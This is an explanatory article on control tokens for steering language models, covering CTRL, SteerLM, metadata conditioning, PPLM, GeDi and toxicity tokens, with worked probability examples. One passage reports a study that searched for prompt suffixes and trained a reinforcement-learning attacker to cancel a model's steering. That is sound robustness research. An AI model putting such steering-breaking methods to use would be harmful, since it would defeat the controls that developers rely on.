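# Control tokens for steering language models: CTRL, SteerLM, metadata conditioning and refusal tokens

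## How a label in the text steers a language model

A control token is a token, or a short string of tokens, that marks some property of a text, such as which website it came from, how a rater scored it, or whether it answers a question or declines to. Developers add these labels to a language model's training text. To get text with a given property, a user then puts the matching label before the prompt, and the model usually continues with text of that kind. Neural machine translation systems were using simple tags this way by 2016. CTRL, a 2019 language model, made this a general method with "control codes" that mostly name a text's source. SteerLM (2023) used strings of ratings instead, and from 2024 several groups added web addresses to pretraining data. With refusal tokens, introduced in December 2024, the model writes the label itself instead of receiving it from the user.

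All of these methods rest on the same bit of probability.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) defines as the basic units of text. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

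Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of four words and the opening "So long and thanks for". The network first gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the four exponentials, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

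The chain rule turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text. If $x$ consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before the $i$-th token, then

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text it has not seen, and lower is better. It is the $n$-th root of $1/p(x)$, so a model that gave every actual token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so comparisons are safest between models that share a tokenizer.

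Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. It does this by minimising the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over positions.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the post-training chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* that supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on a much smaller set of instructions and good responses. A reward model is a separate model that gives a response a numerical score. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred, and is trained to score the preferred response higher. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce responses that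 score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents instruction tuning first, then the reward model, then reinforcement learning and its alternatives.

RLHF moves the model towards one preferred way of responding. Control tokens leave several ways in place and give each of them an address.

### Putting the label first

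Take the pretraining recipe and place a label $c$ in front of each text. The model now reads $c$ before it predicts the text's first token, so every prediction it makes about the text is a prediction given $c$. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, write the result as

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

and the loss for one text is the old loss with $c$ added to the condition:

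$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. This is conditional training.

Steering a language model with a label needs no new architecture because the model already predicts each token from the tokens before it. The label is one or more extra tokens, each with a learned vector like any other token. Attention layers let each position draw on earlier positions, so the label can influence any later point in the text.

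It needs no new loss either, though developers do have to decide whether the label's own tokens count towards the loss. If they count, the model learns the joint probability

$$\log p(c, x) = \log p(c) + \log p(x \mid c),$$

which means that it learns to guess the label as well as to follow it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, include the label in this way. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, leave it out, because in their preliminary experiments training on the label tokens slightly hurt the model's performance on later tasks. The term for the text, $\log p(x \mid c)$, is the same in both cases. But only a model that has had practice at predicting the label can be relied on to write it unaided, and refusal tokens depend on exactly that.

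Nothing in the training recipe forces a model to use the label, but the model learns to use it because the label helps it predict the text, which lowers its loss. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Without labels, the lowest loss a model can reach equals the uncertainty that remains about the coming text once the preceding text is known. Adding a label lowers that minimum by the amount of information the label provides beyond the preceding text. If the label adds no information, training gives the model no reason to associate any behaviour with it. To make the model rely more on the labels, Castillo and colleagues spliced their training documents so that the preceding text was less useful for prediction.

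An ordinary prompt such as "write this politely" works through the same conditional probability as a control token, but the training data differ. On the open web, the word "politely" precedes polite text, rude text and dictionary entries. A control token always appears in a fixed position before text that some procedure has sorted, which gives the model a much more consistent association to learn.

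### A forum, an encyclopaedia and one word

Suppose that 90% of a corpus is forum text and 10% is encyclopaedia text. After a certain prompt, a given word (a piece of slang, say) comes next with probability 0.30 in the forum text and 0.02 in the encyclopaedia text. Assume for now that the prompt itself is equally at home in both. A model that trains on the mixture without labels learns the weighted average:

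$$0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.272.$$

This number matches neither source's figure, and it is close to the forum's only because the forum supplies most of the text. If every training text starts with a label naming its source, "forum" or "encyclopaedia", the model learns a separate number for each. Whoever sets the label when the model is used then selects 0.30 or 0.02.

Knowing the label reduces the loss on this one word only slightly. The average uncertainty about whether the word comes next falls from about 0.844 bits to 0.807 bits. But pretraining adds up such reductions over billions of positions, which is enough to make the label matter.

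The assumption about the prompt deserves a second look, because real prompts carry hints about their source. In general the unlabelled model's prediction is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{c} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)\; p(c \mid x_{<i}),$$

a formula that Castillo and colleagues illustrate with Wikipedia and Reddit. The weight $p(c \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each source given the text so far. If the prompt reads like an encyclopaedia, so that this source has a weight of 80%, the word's probability drops to $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.076$ without any label. So an unlabelled model can be steered too, by anyone who writes a suggestive prompt, and it can also drift by accident when a few forum-like sentences turn up in the context. Setting the label removes the second factor from the formula, and the guess about the source no longer enters.

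Bayes' rule runs the calculation backwards, from the word to the source. Given that the word has appeared, the probability that the text comes from the encyclopaedia is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.272} \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%, down from 10% before the word. This has a consequence for generation: once an unlabelled model happens to produce the word, its later predictions weight the forum at more than 99%, and the rest of the text tends to follow. The same rule lets a model with labels estimate where a text came from. The answer depends on the starting weights, and Keskar and colleagues found that the sources' true shares of the corpus favoured the large sources too heavily, so they gave every source an equal weight. In the example that would raise the encyclopaedia's 0.7% to 6.25%.

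### Four design choices

The formula leaves a good deal open, and methods that use it differ mainly in how their designers settle four matters.

1. What the label records. It can be a fact about where the text came from, such as the web domain in the work of Gao and colleagues, or a judgement of the text, such as a quality score. It can also record the kind of response that follows, as a refusal token does.

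2. Who assigns it in training. A web address comes free with the page. Judgements need a judge, human or automatic: Korbak and colleagues score each sentence or line of code with an automatic measure, for instance a classifier of toxic comments, and mark it "good" if the score reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't.

3. Whether the model is trained to predict it. In the work of Korbak and colleagues it is, and in that of Gao and colleagues it isn't.

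4. Who sets it at use. Korbak and colleagues start every generation with the "good" label. Gao and colleagues let the user prepend an address, real or invented. Where the model can predict the label, it can also set the label itself, and then the user's prompt influences the choice again through $p(c \mid x_{<i})$.

The third and fourth choices are separate but easy to confuse, because a model has to learn to predict a label before it can sensibly choose one. The model of Korbak and colleagues is trained to predict its labels, but in use the developer sets the first label instead of letting the model predict it.

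### What the label can select, and how reliably

A label selects behaviour that the training data already contain. If no text in the corpus is both correct and easy to read, the model has no examples from which to learn a label for that combination. According to *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021), the main drawback of conditional training is that somebody has to build a dataset with the wanted features, and the finished model is restricted to the codes in that dataset.

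A label made of ordinary text can work even if the model never saw it in training. Gao and colleagues improved their model's answers to common-knowledge questions by prepending www.factquizmaster.com, a site that does not exist. The invented name probably works because it shares pieces with real addresses and real words, which makes its representation similar to that of quiz-like text the model did see. I would not read the improvement as new behaviour.

 

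Adherence is how often the generated text has the property that its control token names. The model learns this to some degree, but it can't be guaranteed. One limit is labelling errors in the training data, which the model reproduces. If a tenth of the texts labelled "encyclopaedia" were really forum posts, the word from the example would follow that label with probability $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$, more than twice the true encyclopaedia figure of 0.02.

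Even with a consistent labeller, the model only approximates $p(x \mid c)$. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each of their models and scored them for toxicity. The average score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the "good" label, about thirteen times lower, but some of the text was still toxic. They scored the samples with the same classifier that had assigned the labels, so the results measure toxicity as that classifier rates it, and a human reader might rate it differently.

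Steering is harder when the label conflicts with the rest of the prompt, because the two nearly always agree in training and the model has had little practice with conflicts. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters to follow a list of rated features in its prompt, as SteerLM does, and then searched for suffixes to the user's instruction that would cancel the steering. Under one automated search, the model kept 73% of its original score for showing the requested concept. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke the steering for 11 of 33 concepts. Their own design is more complex than plain conditional training and feeds the labels through a separate encoder, which the text cannot alter. It kept 92% of its score under the search and lost 2 of 37 concepts to the trained attacker. The researchers were testing their own system, on small models and with a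 language model as judge. Still, the results fit the formula, in which a label in the same stream as the prompt is one piece of evidence among many and other text can outweigh it.

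## 2016 to 2019: From tags in machine translation to CTRL

German has an informal "you" ("du") and a polite one ("Sie"), and an English sentence such as "Are you kidding?" doesn't indicate which a translator should use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, let the user choose. They added a token for the informal or polite form to the end of the English sentence and trained a translation model on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. They used grammatical rules to label the German sentences. Sentences with an informal pronoun or an imperative verb were labeled informal, those with a polite pronoun were labeled polite, and the rest were labeled neutral.

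The model saw the token on only half of the labelled sentences, so it also learned to translate without one. Half of the neutral sentences carried a random token, so the model learned to ignore the token where the German had no form of address. Of 2,000 test sentences containing "you", 351 had polite translations without a token and 1,728 with the polite token, according to the same rules. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match a human translation, rose from 20.7 to 23.9 when each sentence carried the token that fitted its human translation. Other words in a sentence could still outweigh the token. "You foolish boy" was translated with the familiar "du" even with the polite token, since people rarely say "foolish" or "boy" to someone they address formally.

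Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, used a token at the start of the input to name the language to translate into. They left the architecture unchanged, and a single model could then handle twelve language pairs. One model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, a pair it had never seen, with a BLEU score of 21.62. This was clearly worse than translating through English, which scored 30.91. Between Spanish and Japanese, direct translation scored 9.14, about half the 18.00 for translating through English.

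*Controllable Abstractive Summarization* (Fan, Grangier and Auli, 2017) applied the technique to news summaries. It sorted them into ten bins by length and put a marker for the bin before each article. Other markers specified the news outlet whose style to imitate, or a person or place to mention. When the requested name came from the article's first three sentences, it appeared in 61% of the summaries, against 15% for a model without markers. For names from anywhere in the article, the figures were 34% and 8%. The model usually left out requested minor names from far down the article, which human summaries also seldom mention.

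All these models worked from a source text, so the tag only had to specify what that text left open. A language model that generates text without a source has much more left open. Ficler and Goldberg (2017) had steered such a model within a single field, film reviews, by giving it a vector that encoded sentiment, topic and four features of style (*Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*). CTRL used tokens to steer one model across many kinds of text.

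### Where CTRL's codes stand in the text

Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters. They collected 180 GB of text and reduced it to 140 GB by filtering it and storing it in compressed form. The text came from Wikipedia in four languages, out-of-copyright books, news, Amazon reviews, a large collection of web pages, 45 sections of the discussion site Reddit, parliamentary and United Nations translations, and sets of questions and answers.

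Keskar and colleagues made control codes from information that already came with the text, such as a review's star rating, the name of a post's forum or a web page's address, so nobody had to rate or sort the text by hand. Sennrich and colleagues, by contrast, had needed a grammar parser to get their labels.

The training data is one long stream of tokens, cut into sequences of 256 tokens, or 512 in a second version of the model. Each sequence comes from a single domain and begins with the code for that domain. All the other codes stay in their places in the stream, often at the start of a document.

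Each Amazon review in the training data opens with "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, followed by the customer's text. When a long review is split between two sequences, the second begins with the code "Reviews", like every other sequence from that domain, but the rating is in the first, where the model can no longer see it. The domain code is therefore the only label that is sure to accompany every token.

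Keskar and colleagues took this special treatment of the domain from translation. Kobus, Crego and Senellart (2016), in *Domain Control for Neural Machine Translation*, labeled English sentences by domain, such as medical, literary or parliamentary, before translating them into French. They compared two labeling methods against a model with the same data and no tags. Adding a single tag at the end of the sentence raised the BLEU score in four of six domains and lowered it in two. Attaching the domain to every word raised the score in all six, by 0.26 to 0.92 points. CTRL uses a single token but repeats it at the start of each sequence, which at least keeps the label nearby.

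A code's position also determines whether the model learns to predict it. Nothing comes before the domain code, so the model never has to predict it. A rating comes later in the stream, where the training loss covers it like any other token. CTRL therefore learns to write ratings as well as to follow them. In one published sample, given the code "Reviews" and the prompt "A knife", the model finishes a short review, writes "Rating: 4.0" unprompted and starts another review. *PatentTransformer-2* (Lee and Hsiang, 2020) later dropped the special first position and fed all its labels for parts of a patent to the model as ordinary tokens.

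Every CTRL training sequence carries a domain code, so a user always has to supply one. Sennrich and colleagues had avoided this requirement by omitting the tag from half of their labelled sentences. Kobus and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier to predict the domain of each sentence. It was correct for 83% to 98% of sentences, depending on the domain, and translations made with the predicted tags still scored higher than those of the untagged model in every domain.

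In other respects CTRL is an ordinary transformer with 48 layers. Its vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens is roughly four times as large as those of similar models at the time. Each token has 1,280 parameters, so the vocabulary takes up about 320 million, or a fifth of the model. The large vocabulary keeps common words whole, so 256 tokens cover more text. Training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips. The two versions differed little in quality over their first 256 tokens, and either can write longer texts by moving its window along.

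### From "Wikipedia" to an invented web address

The main codes, the text behind them and the further codes that can follow them are these:

| Domain code | Training text | Codes that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | none |
| Books | out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg | none |
| News | articles from CNN, the Daily Mail, the New York Times and others | none |
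| Reviews | Amazon reviews | "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Links | a collection of web pages | a whole or partial web address |
| Horror, Legal, Diet and others | one section of Reddit each | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Questions | questions with answers | "Q:" and "A:" |
| Translation | sentences in two languages | the names of the languages |

Changing only the domain code greatly changes the text CTRL generates from the same prompt. Under "Horror", it continues "A knife" with a scream and a weeping spider, and under "Reviews", with a customer whose husband cuts up his own meat. It continues "My neighbor is" with a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal".

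The code selects all of a source's distinctive features, including ones a user may not want. Given "Books" and the prompt "Anarchism is", the model writes a passable nineteenth-century polemic, with lines that break in mid-sentence as they do in plain-text files of old books. The model can also match a source's style without being accurate. With the encyclopaedia code, the same prompt produces text that reads like Wikipedia but wrongly credits the French anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon with *The Poverty of Philosophy*, which Karl Marx wrote against him.

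Additional codes after the domain code narrow the text further. In two samples generated without a prompt, "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 1.0" produced complaints about a flimsy case and a device that would not charge. The product changed along with the rating because no prompt specified it. After a Reddit code, "Title:" makes the model begin with a headline, and "Text:" makes it begin with the post itself.

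Web addresses give the finest control. Keskar and colleagues put the address of each page in the web collection at the start of its text. An address usually consists of many tokens, which identify the site, the section and the date, and often include a few words about the subject. A user can recombine these parts into an address for a page that doesn't exist.

One set of samples uses an invented CNN web address that ends in words about a US president meeting a British prime minister. The story is about George W. Bush when the address contains 2007, Barack Obama when it contains 2014, and Donald Trump when it contains 2018. Only the year changes, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one with the ratings. The samples also show that the model ties dates to facts only loosely. The 2007 address gives the date as 20 September, but the story has Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that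 June. The 2018 story announces Trump's first meeting with Theresa May, which had taken place in January 2017. The model produces names that often appeared near the year in its training text, so it can name the right president and still get the prime minister wrong.

Other parts of the address have a similar effect. An address about a "star" being "spotted" produces astronomy news if the site is CNN's, and a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder if the site belongs to an entertainment programme. An address about an interview with George Clooney produces text about his acting career if it contains the word "style", and about his views on the Trump administration if it contains "politics". From 2024, several groups again used web addresses as labels for pretraining.

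Task codes constrain the text most. Given "Questions", then "Q:" and a question about the capital of India, the model writes "New Delhi" after "A:". For "Translation", the code is followed by the word "English", a sentence, and the word "French", and the model fills in the translation. In both cases, the output depends on both the code and the layout of the training examples. After answering, the model generates new questions or sentence pairs, because that is what came next in training.

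Control codes can also be combined in ways that do not appear in the training data. Keskar and colleagues combined the "Diet" code with the English-to-German translation format and the prompt "lost 10 kgs!". The model translated the phrase, then wrote more lines on the same theme, each with a German translation. Under the "Translation" code, successive lines are unrelated because the training data for that domain consisted of shuffled single sentences. Posts in the diet forum had several connected lines, which made the combined output coherent as well. In another example, a French title under the "Politics" code produced a French post about American immigration policy, although Keskar and colleagues found no such example in the training data.

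This resembles the translation from Portuguese to Spanish in the work of Johnson and colleagues, who measured the loss in quality on a test set and found it much larger for unrelated languages. For CTRL, we have only the two examples, which are not enough to show which combinations fail.

The rest of the evidence that CTRL's codes work also consists of sample texts, about two dozen in all. Keskar and colleagues do not report how they chose the samples, how many others they generated, or how often a text did not match its code. The samples show that changing the code can drastically change the text while the prompt stays fixed. They do not show whether "Rating: 1.0" produces a bad review in 70% of cases or in 99%, which anyone relying on the code would need to know.

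Measuring whether output matched the requested control was already common practice. Sennrich and colleagues had counted polite pronouns, and Fan and colleagues had counted requested names and plotted summary length against the length marker. A broad model is harder to test because a program has no simple rule for checking whether text is "written like a Reddit horror story". But a sentiment classifier could easily have tested control by rating. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) did make such a count in *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, after fine-tuning CTRL on their own codes. They found the requested aspect of a debate in 74% to 79% of the generated arguments, against 8% for a model they had not trained on aspects.

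### Penalised sampling

A control code shapes the model's probabilities, and some rule still has to turn those probabilities into text. If $s_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, the usual rule draws the next token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ this is the plain softmax. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and as $T$ approaches zero the top token takes nearly all of the probability. Always taking the top token is called greedy decoding. Many systems also restrict the draw to the few most likely tokens.

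When asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some probability to Melbourne, Sydney and other cities, so random sampling will sometimes pick the wrong one. Greedy decoding avoids this error by always choosing the most probable token, but it tends to get stuck repeating phrases or whole sentences.

Keskar and colleagues decode almost greedily and discourage repetition with a penalty. Let $g$ be the list of tokens generated so far. Then

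$$p_i = \frac{\exp\big(s_i/(T \cdot I(i \in g))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s_j/(T \cdot I(j \in g))\big)},$$

where $I$ equals $\theta$ for a token that is already in the list and 1 for any other. A value of $\theta = 1$ gives back the usual rule. They found that greedy decoding with $\theta \approx 1.2$ balanced truthful text against repetition well. The penalty applies only when the model generates text and plays no part in its training.

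In the toy example used to explain softmax, "all" had the highest score, 1.2, followed by "the" with 0.9. If "all" has already appeared, its score falls to $1.2/1.2 = 1.0$. That is still higher than 0.9, so greedy decoding picks "all" again. A used token with a positive score is repeated only if its score is more than 1.2 times that of the best unused token. A word that the model strongly favours can therefore recur, as names and articles have to, but one that is only slightly ahead is not picked again. Fan and colleagues had used a stricter rule that prevented any sequence of three tokens from occurring twice in a summary.

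A flaw in the formula is that it slightly rewards repeated tokens whose scores are negative. In the example, if "that" has already appeared, dividing its score of −0.5 by 1.2 gives about −0.42, and its probability rises from 8.1% to 8.7%. The penalty's strength also depends on the general level of the scores. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but a used "all" would then drop from 11.2 to 9.3, well below the 10.9 of "the". The value 1.2 suited CTRL's scores, and another model may need a different one. Keskar and colleagues add that the method works only if the model has learned sufficiently reliable probabilities, because greedy decoding always picks the highest-scoring token, even when it is wrong.

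### Source attribution

The domain codes divide the training data into sets that do not overlap, so a user can apply Bayes' rule, as in the forum example, to rank the possible sources of a whole text:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

The model computes how probable the text is after each domain code in turn, without generating any text. The prior, $p(c)$, is the starting weight of each source.

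The logarithm of the formula shows why Keskar and colleagues had reason to prefer equal weights to the sources' true shares of the data:

$$\log p(c \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) + \log p(c) + \text{constant}.$$

Each token of the text adds a term to the sum, while the prior adds only one in total, so the prior would hardly matter on a long text. On a sentence of six or seven tokens, it can decide the ranking. With the true shares as the prior, a source with a hundred times as much data as another starts out a hundred times as likely, and so short a sentence may not hold enough evidence to outweigh that. With equal weights, the prior has no effect, and the ranking depends only on how well each code predicts the text.

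Many of the results look sensible. The model ranks Reddit's legal advice forum as the most likely source of a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, followed by the forums for personal finance and frugal living. It assigns the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet to the old books, and a warning about carbohydrates to three forums on fitness and weight loss. Keskar and colleagues ran these tests with the 256-token version, which had trained for longer and gave better estimates of the source.

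Adding a full stop also changes which sources CTRL ranks as most likely. For "Global warming is a lie" without one, it ranks a forum where people ask for simple explanations first, the science forum second and a forum for unpopular opinions third. With a full stop, unpopular opinions come first, a forum for conspiracy theories second and science third.

Keskar and colleagues report this sensitivity without explaining it, but the formula shows how it can arise. The full stop is one more piece of text to predict, so it multiplies each source's probability by how likely that source is to end the sentence there. In a text this short, that factor can matter as much as the claim itself. Suppose one forum gives the bare words twice the probability that another does. If the first forum follows them with a full stop 10% of the time and the second does so 40% of the time, the second becomes twice as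 probable as the first. Such a difference could arise because a forum full of requests for explanation might well continue the sentence where one full of blunt opinions would stop.

The model ranks the same two forums first and second for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", again without a full stop, as it does for "Global warming is a lie". The ranking evidently depends more on the topic and phrasing than on the side taken. Likewise, the model links a sentence opposing votes for women first to the forum on Christianity and second to the one on atheism. People dispute a claim in the same forums where others make it, so a high rank is no evidence that a forum's members agree with the text. Keskar and colleagues warn that attribution cannot measure whether a statement is true, and describe it as a tool for studying correlations in the data.

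The ranking also includes only sources that have a control code, even when the text came from none of them. Refusal tokens later used a related quantity, the probability of a label given the user's prompt, but in that case the model predicts the label directly and doesn't need a separate run for each label.

Keskar and colleagues released the full trained models. They argued that openness and replicability are central to science, and that past moratoriums by researchers had been inadequate for governing technologies with both good and harmful uses. Instead, they had experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, review the release beforehand, published a code of conduct, and asked users to report how they used the model.

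## 2019 to 2021: Control codes against steering at generation time

Keskar and colleagues fixed CTRL's codes, about 50 of them, before training. There was no code for the military or for space, and adding one meant collecting labelled text and training the whole model again. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues raised this objection the same year in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). They accepted that CTRL wrote good text, since it was trained to model $p(x \mid c)$ directly, but they wanted to steer a model that somebody else had already trained.

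Bayes' rule offers a way:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x).$$

An ordinary language model supplies $p(x)$. The other factor, $p(c \mid x)$, is the estimated probability that a text has the wanted property. It comes from a classifier, which can be very small, and a new property requires only a new classifier. But the formula scores whole texts, while a language model generates one token at a time. The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM) and GeDi are two methods for dealing with this mismatch.

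### PPLM: shifting the activations

Dathathri and colleagues used a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with 345 million parameters, and left all of these unchanged. They altered its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it reads. A transformer stores some of these for every earlier token, and its predictions depend on the earlier text only through this store, $H$. PPLM produces each new token in four steps:

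1. GPT-2 reads the text so far, and the classifier estimates how likely the text is to have the property.
2. The program works backwards through the network to find the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to $H$ would raise that estimate fastest.
3. It shifts $H$ a little in that direction, and repeats this three to ten times.
4. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the shifted $H$, and the program draws one of the ten most likely tokens.

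Each shift follows the rule

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(c \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}},$$

where $\Delta H$ is the total shift so far, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and $\gamma$ sets how far the rule evens out large and small gradients. A strength of zero gives back plain GPT-2.

Without constraints, the shifts soon produce nonsense that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore penalises departures from GPT-2's original predictions. It also samples each token from a weighted average of the shifted and original probabilities, with most of the weight on the shifted ones.

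For topics, the classifier was a list of words. Its estimate was the total probability GPT-2 gave to those words as the next token, so the classifier needed no training. Steering also made related words outside the list more likely. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single layer, with about 1,000 parameters per property, on film reviews.

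Finally, PPLM generates several texts, discards the repetitive ones and keeps the one that the classifier scores highest. For sentiment, this selection helped more than the shifts did. Human raters found the right sentiment in 19.3% of plain GPT-2's texts, 39.6% with the shifts alone and 73.7% with both shifts and selection. For topics, the shifts helped more, raising the share of on-topic texts from 11.1% to 46.9%, and selection added about five percentage points.

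### GeDi: a labelled model as the classifier

*GeDi* (2020) adjusts the large model's output probabilities rather than its activations. Its classifier is a second, usually smaller, language model trained with control codes, as CTRL was. The CTRL paper had used Bayes' rule to rank the likely sources of a finished text. GeDi applies the rule at every step of generation, to every possible next token.

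The smaller model reads the text so far twice, once after the code for the wanted property $c$ and once after the code for its opposite. For each possible next token $v$, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text, with $v$ added, has the wanted property:

$$p(c \mid x_{<i}, v) = \frac{p(c)\, p(x_{<i}, v \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(c')\, p(x_{<i}, v \mid c')},$$

where $c'$ runs over the two codes. The large model's probability for $v$ is multiplied by this estimate, raised to a power $\omega$ that sets the strength:

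$$p'(v) \propto p_{\text{large}}(v \mid x_{<i})\; p(c \mid x_{<i}, v)^{\omega}.$$

An ordinary classifier would have to score each candidate token separately, which takes tens of thousands of runs for every token generated. A language model conditioned on labels needs only two runs per token, because each run gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

In the earlier example of the forum and the encyclopaedia, suppose that a small labelled model has learned how likely the slang word is in each source, gives both sources equal starting weight, and steers a large unlabelled model towards the encyclopaedia. The small model gives the slang word a 6.25% chance of coming from the encyclopaedia, and all other words, taken together, a 58.3% chance. With $\omega = 1$, the slang word's probability falls from 0.272 to about 0.038. With $\omega = 2$, it falls to about 0.004, well below the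 0.02 of real encyclopaedia text. Turning up the strength can therefore produce text that is more typical of the label than the training texts with that label.

Reweighting works only as well as its classifier. Dathathri and colleagues had tried the same product of two probabilities as a baseline, using their single-layer sentiment classifier, and raters found the right sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, no better than plain GPT-2. GeDi replaces that classifier with a whole language model, so a new property again requires labelled text and training, though only of the smaller model.

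### PPLM against CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with CTRL on seven topics and two sentiments. CTRL had usable codes for five of the topics but none for military or space. Some of the codes matched only loosely, such as "Christianity" for religion and "Technologies" for computers. For sentiment, the researchers used "Reviews" with a rating of 5.0 or 1.0. Both models continued the same short openings, such as "In summary" or "The chicken", and three raters judged each pair of texts without knowing which model had written which.

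| Human rating | CTRL | PPLM |
|---|---|---|
| Text is on the topic | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| Fluency of topic texts (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Text has the right sentiment | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Fluency of sentiment texts (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.36 |

CTRL's near-greedy sampling produces practically the same text every time, so it contributed only one text per opening, 100 on topics and 30 on sentiment. Its 6.7-point lead on sentiment is therefore a difference of two texts, and chance could easily produce either this gap or the one on topics. CTRL led on sentiment even though PPLM's output was selected from several attempts, which had nearly doubled PPLM's sentiment score.

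The missing topics skew the comparison in the other direction, against PPLM. In their discussion, Dathathri and colleagues compare CTRL's 50.0% on five topics with PPLM's 51.7% on all seven, but the two topics CTRL lacked, military and space, were among PPLM's three weakest. On the five shared topics, PPLM averaged about 58% in the same ratings.

The scores behind CTRL's average also varied widely by topic. Raters judged all of the "Christianity" texts to be on topic, but only half of those for politics, 40% for science, 35% for computers and 25% for "Legal". A code that names a forum selects whatever people post there, which may not match a rater's idea of the topic. The two systems also differed in size, training data and sampling. Still, the comparison shows that a small classifier could steer an unmodified model roughly as well as control codes steered a model nearly five times as large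 that had trained on them from the start.

### A token for non-toxic text

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) compared a control token with alternative methods on the same base model, the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They split each of 100,000 web sentences in half, used the first halves as prompts and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial classifier, and counted scores of at least 0.5 as toxic.

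For the control token, they put a "toxic" or "nontoxic" token before each of about 150,000 randomly chosen web documents, trained GPT-2 further on these, and placed the "nontoxic" token before every prompt at use. The main rival was further training on a similar number of very clean documents, without any token. Three other methods changed only the generation: PPLM with a toxicity classifier, a ban on a list of offensive words, and a learned bonus for words associated with non-toxic text. The figures are the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation:

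| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 48% | 88% |
| "Nontoxic" control token | 44% | 84% |
| Further training on clean text | 23% | 59% |
| Bonus for non-toxic words | 39% | 80% |
| Ban on offensive words | 43% | 81% |
| PPLM (10 continuations per prompt) | 17% | 49% |

The control token did no better than the list of banned words, probably in large part because of the data. The clean documents were the least toxic 2% of the corpus, with scores of 0.032 or lower. If Gehman and colleagues used their usual threshold of 0.5, the "nontoxic" token covered documents with scores up to fifteen times as high. Only 2.1% of the corpus lay above that threshold, so roughly 3,000 of the 150,000 documents would have carried the "toxic" token. When 98% of all text has the same label, $p(x \mid \text{nontoxic})$ is almost the same as $p(x)$, and a model could follow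 the token correctly with little visible effect. The label also carries at most 0.15 bits of information per document, so using it would barely lower the training loss. A fair test would have trained the token on a balanced mixture of very clean and very toxic documents. Korbak and colleagues later got a far larger reduction in toxicity by labeling single sentences throughout pretraining.

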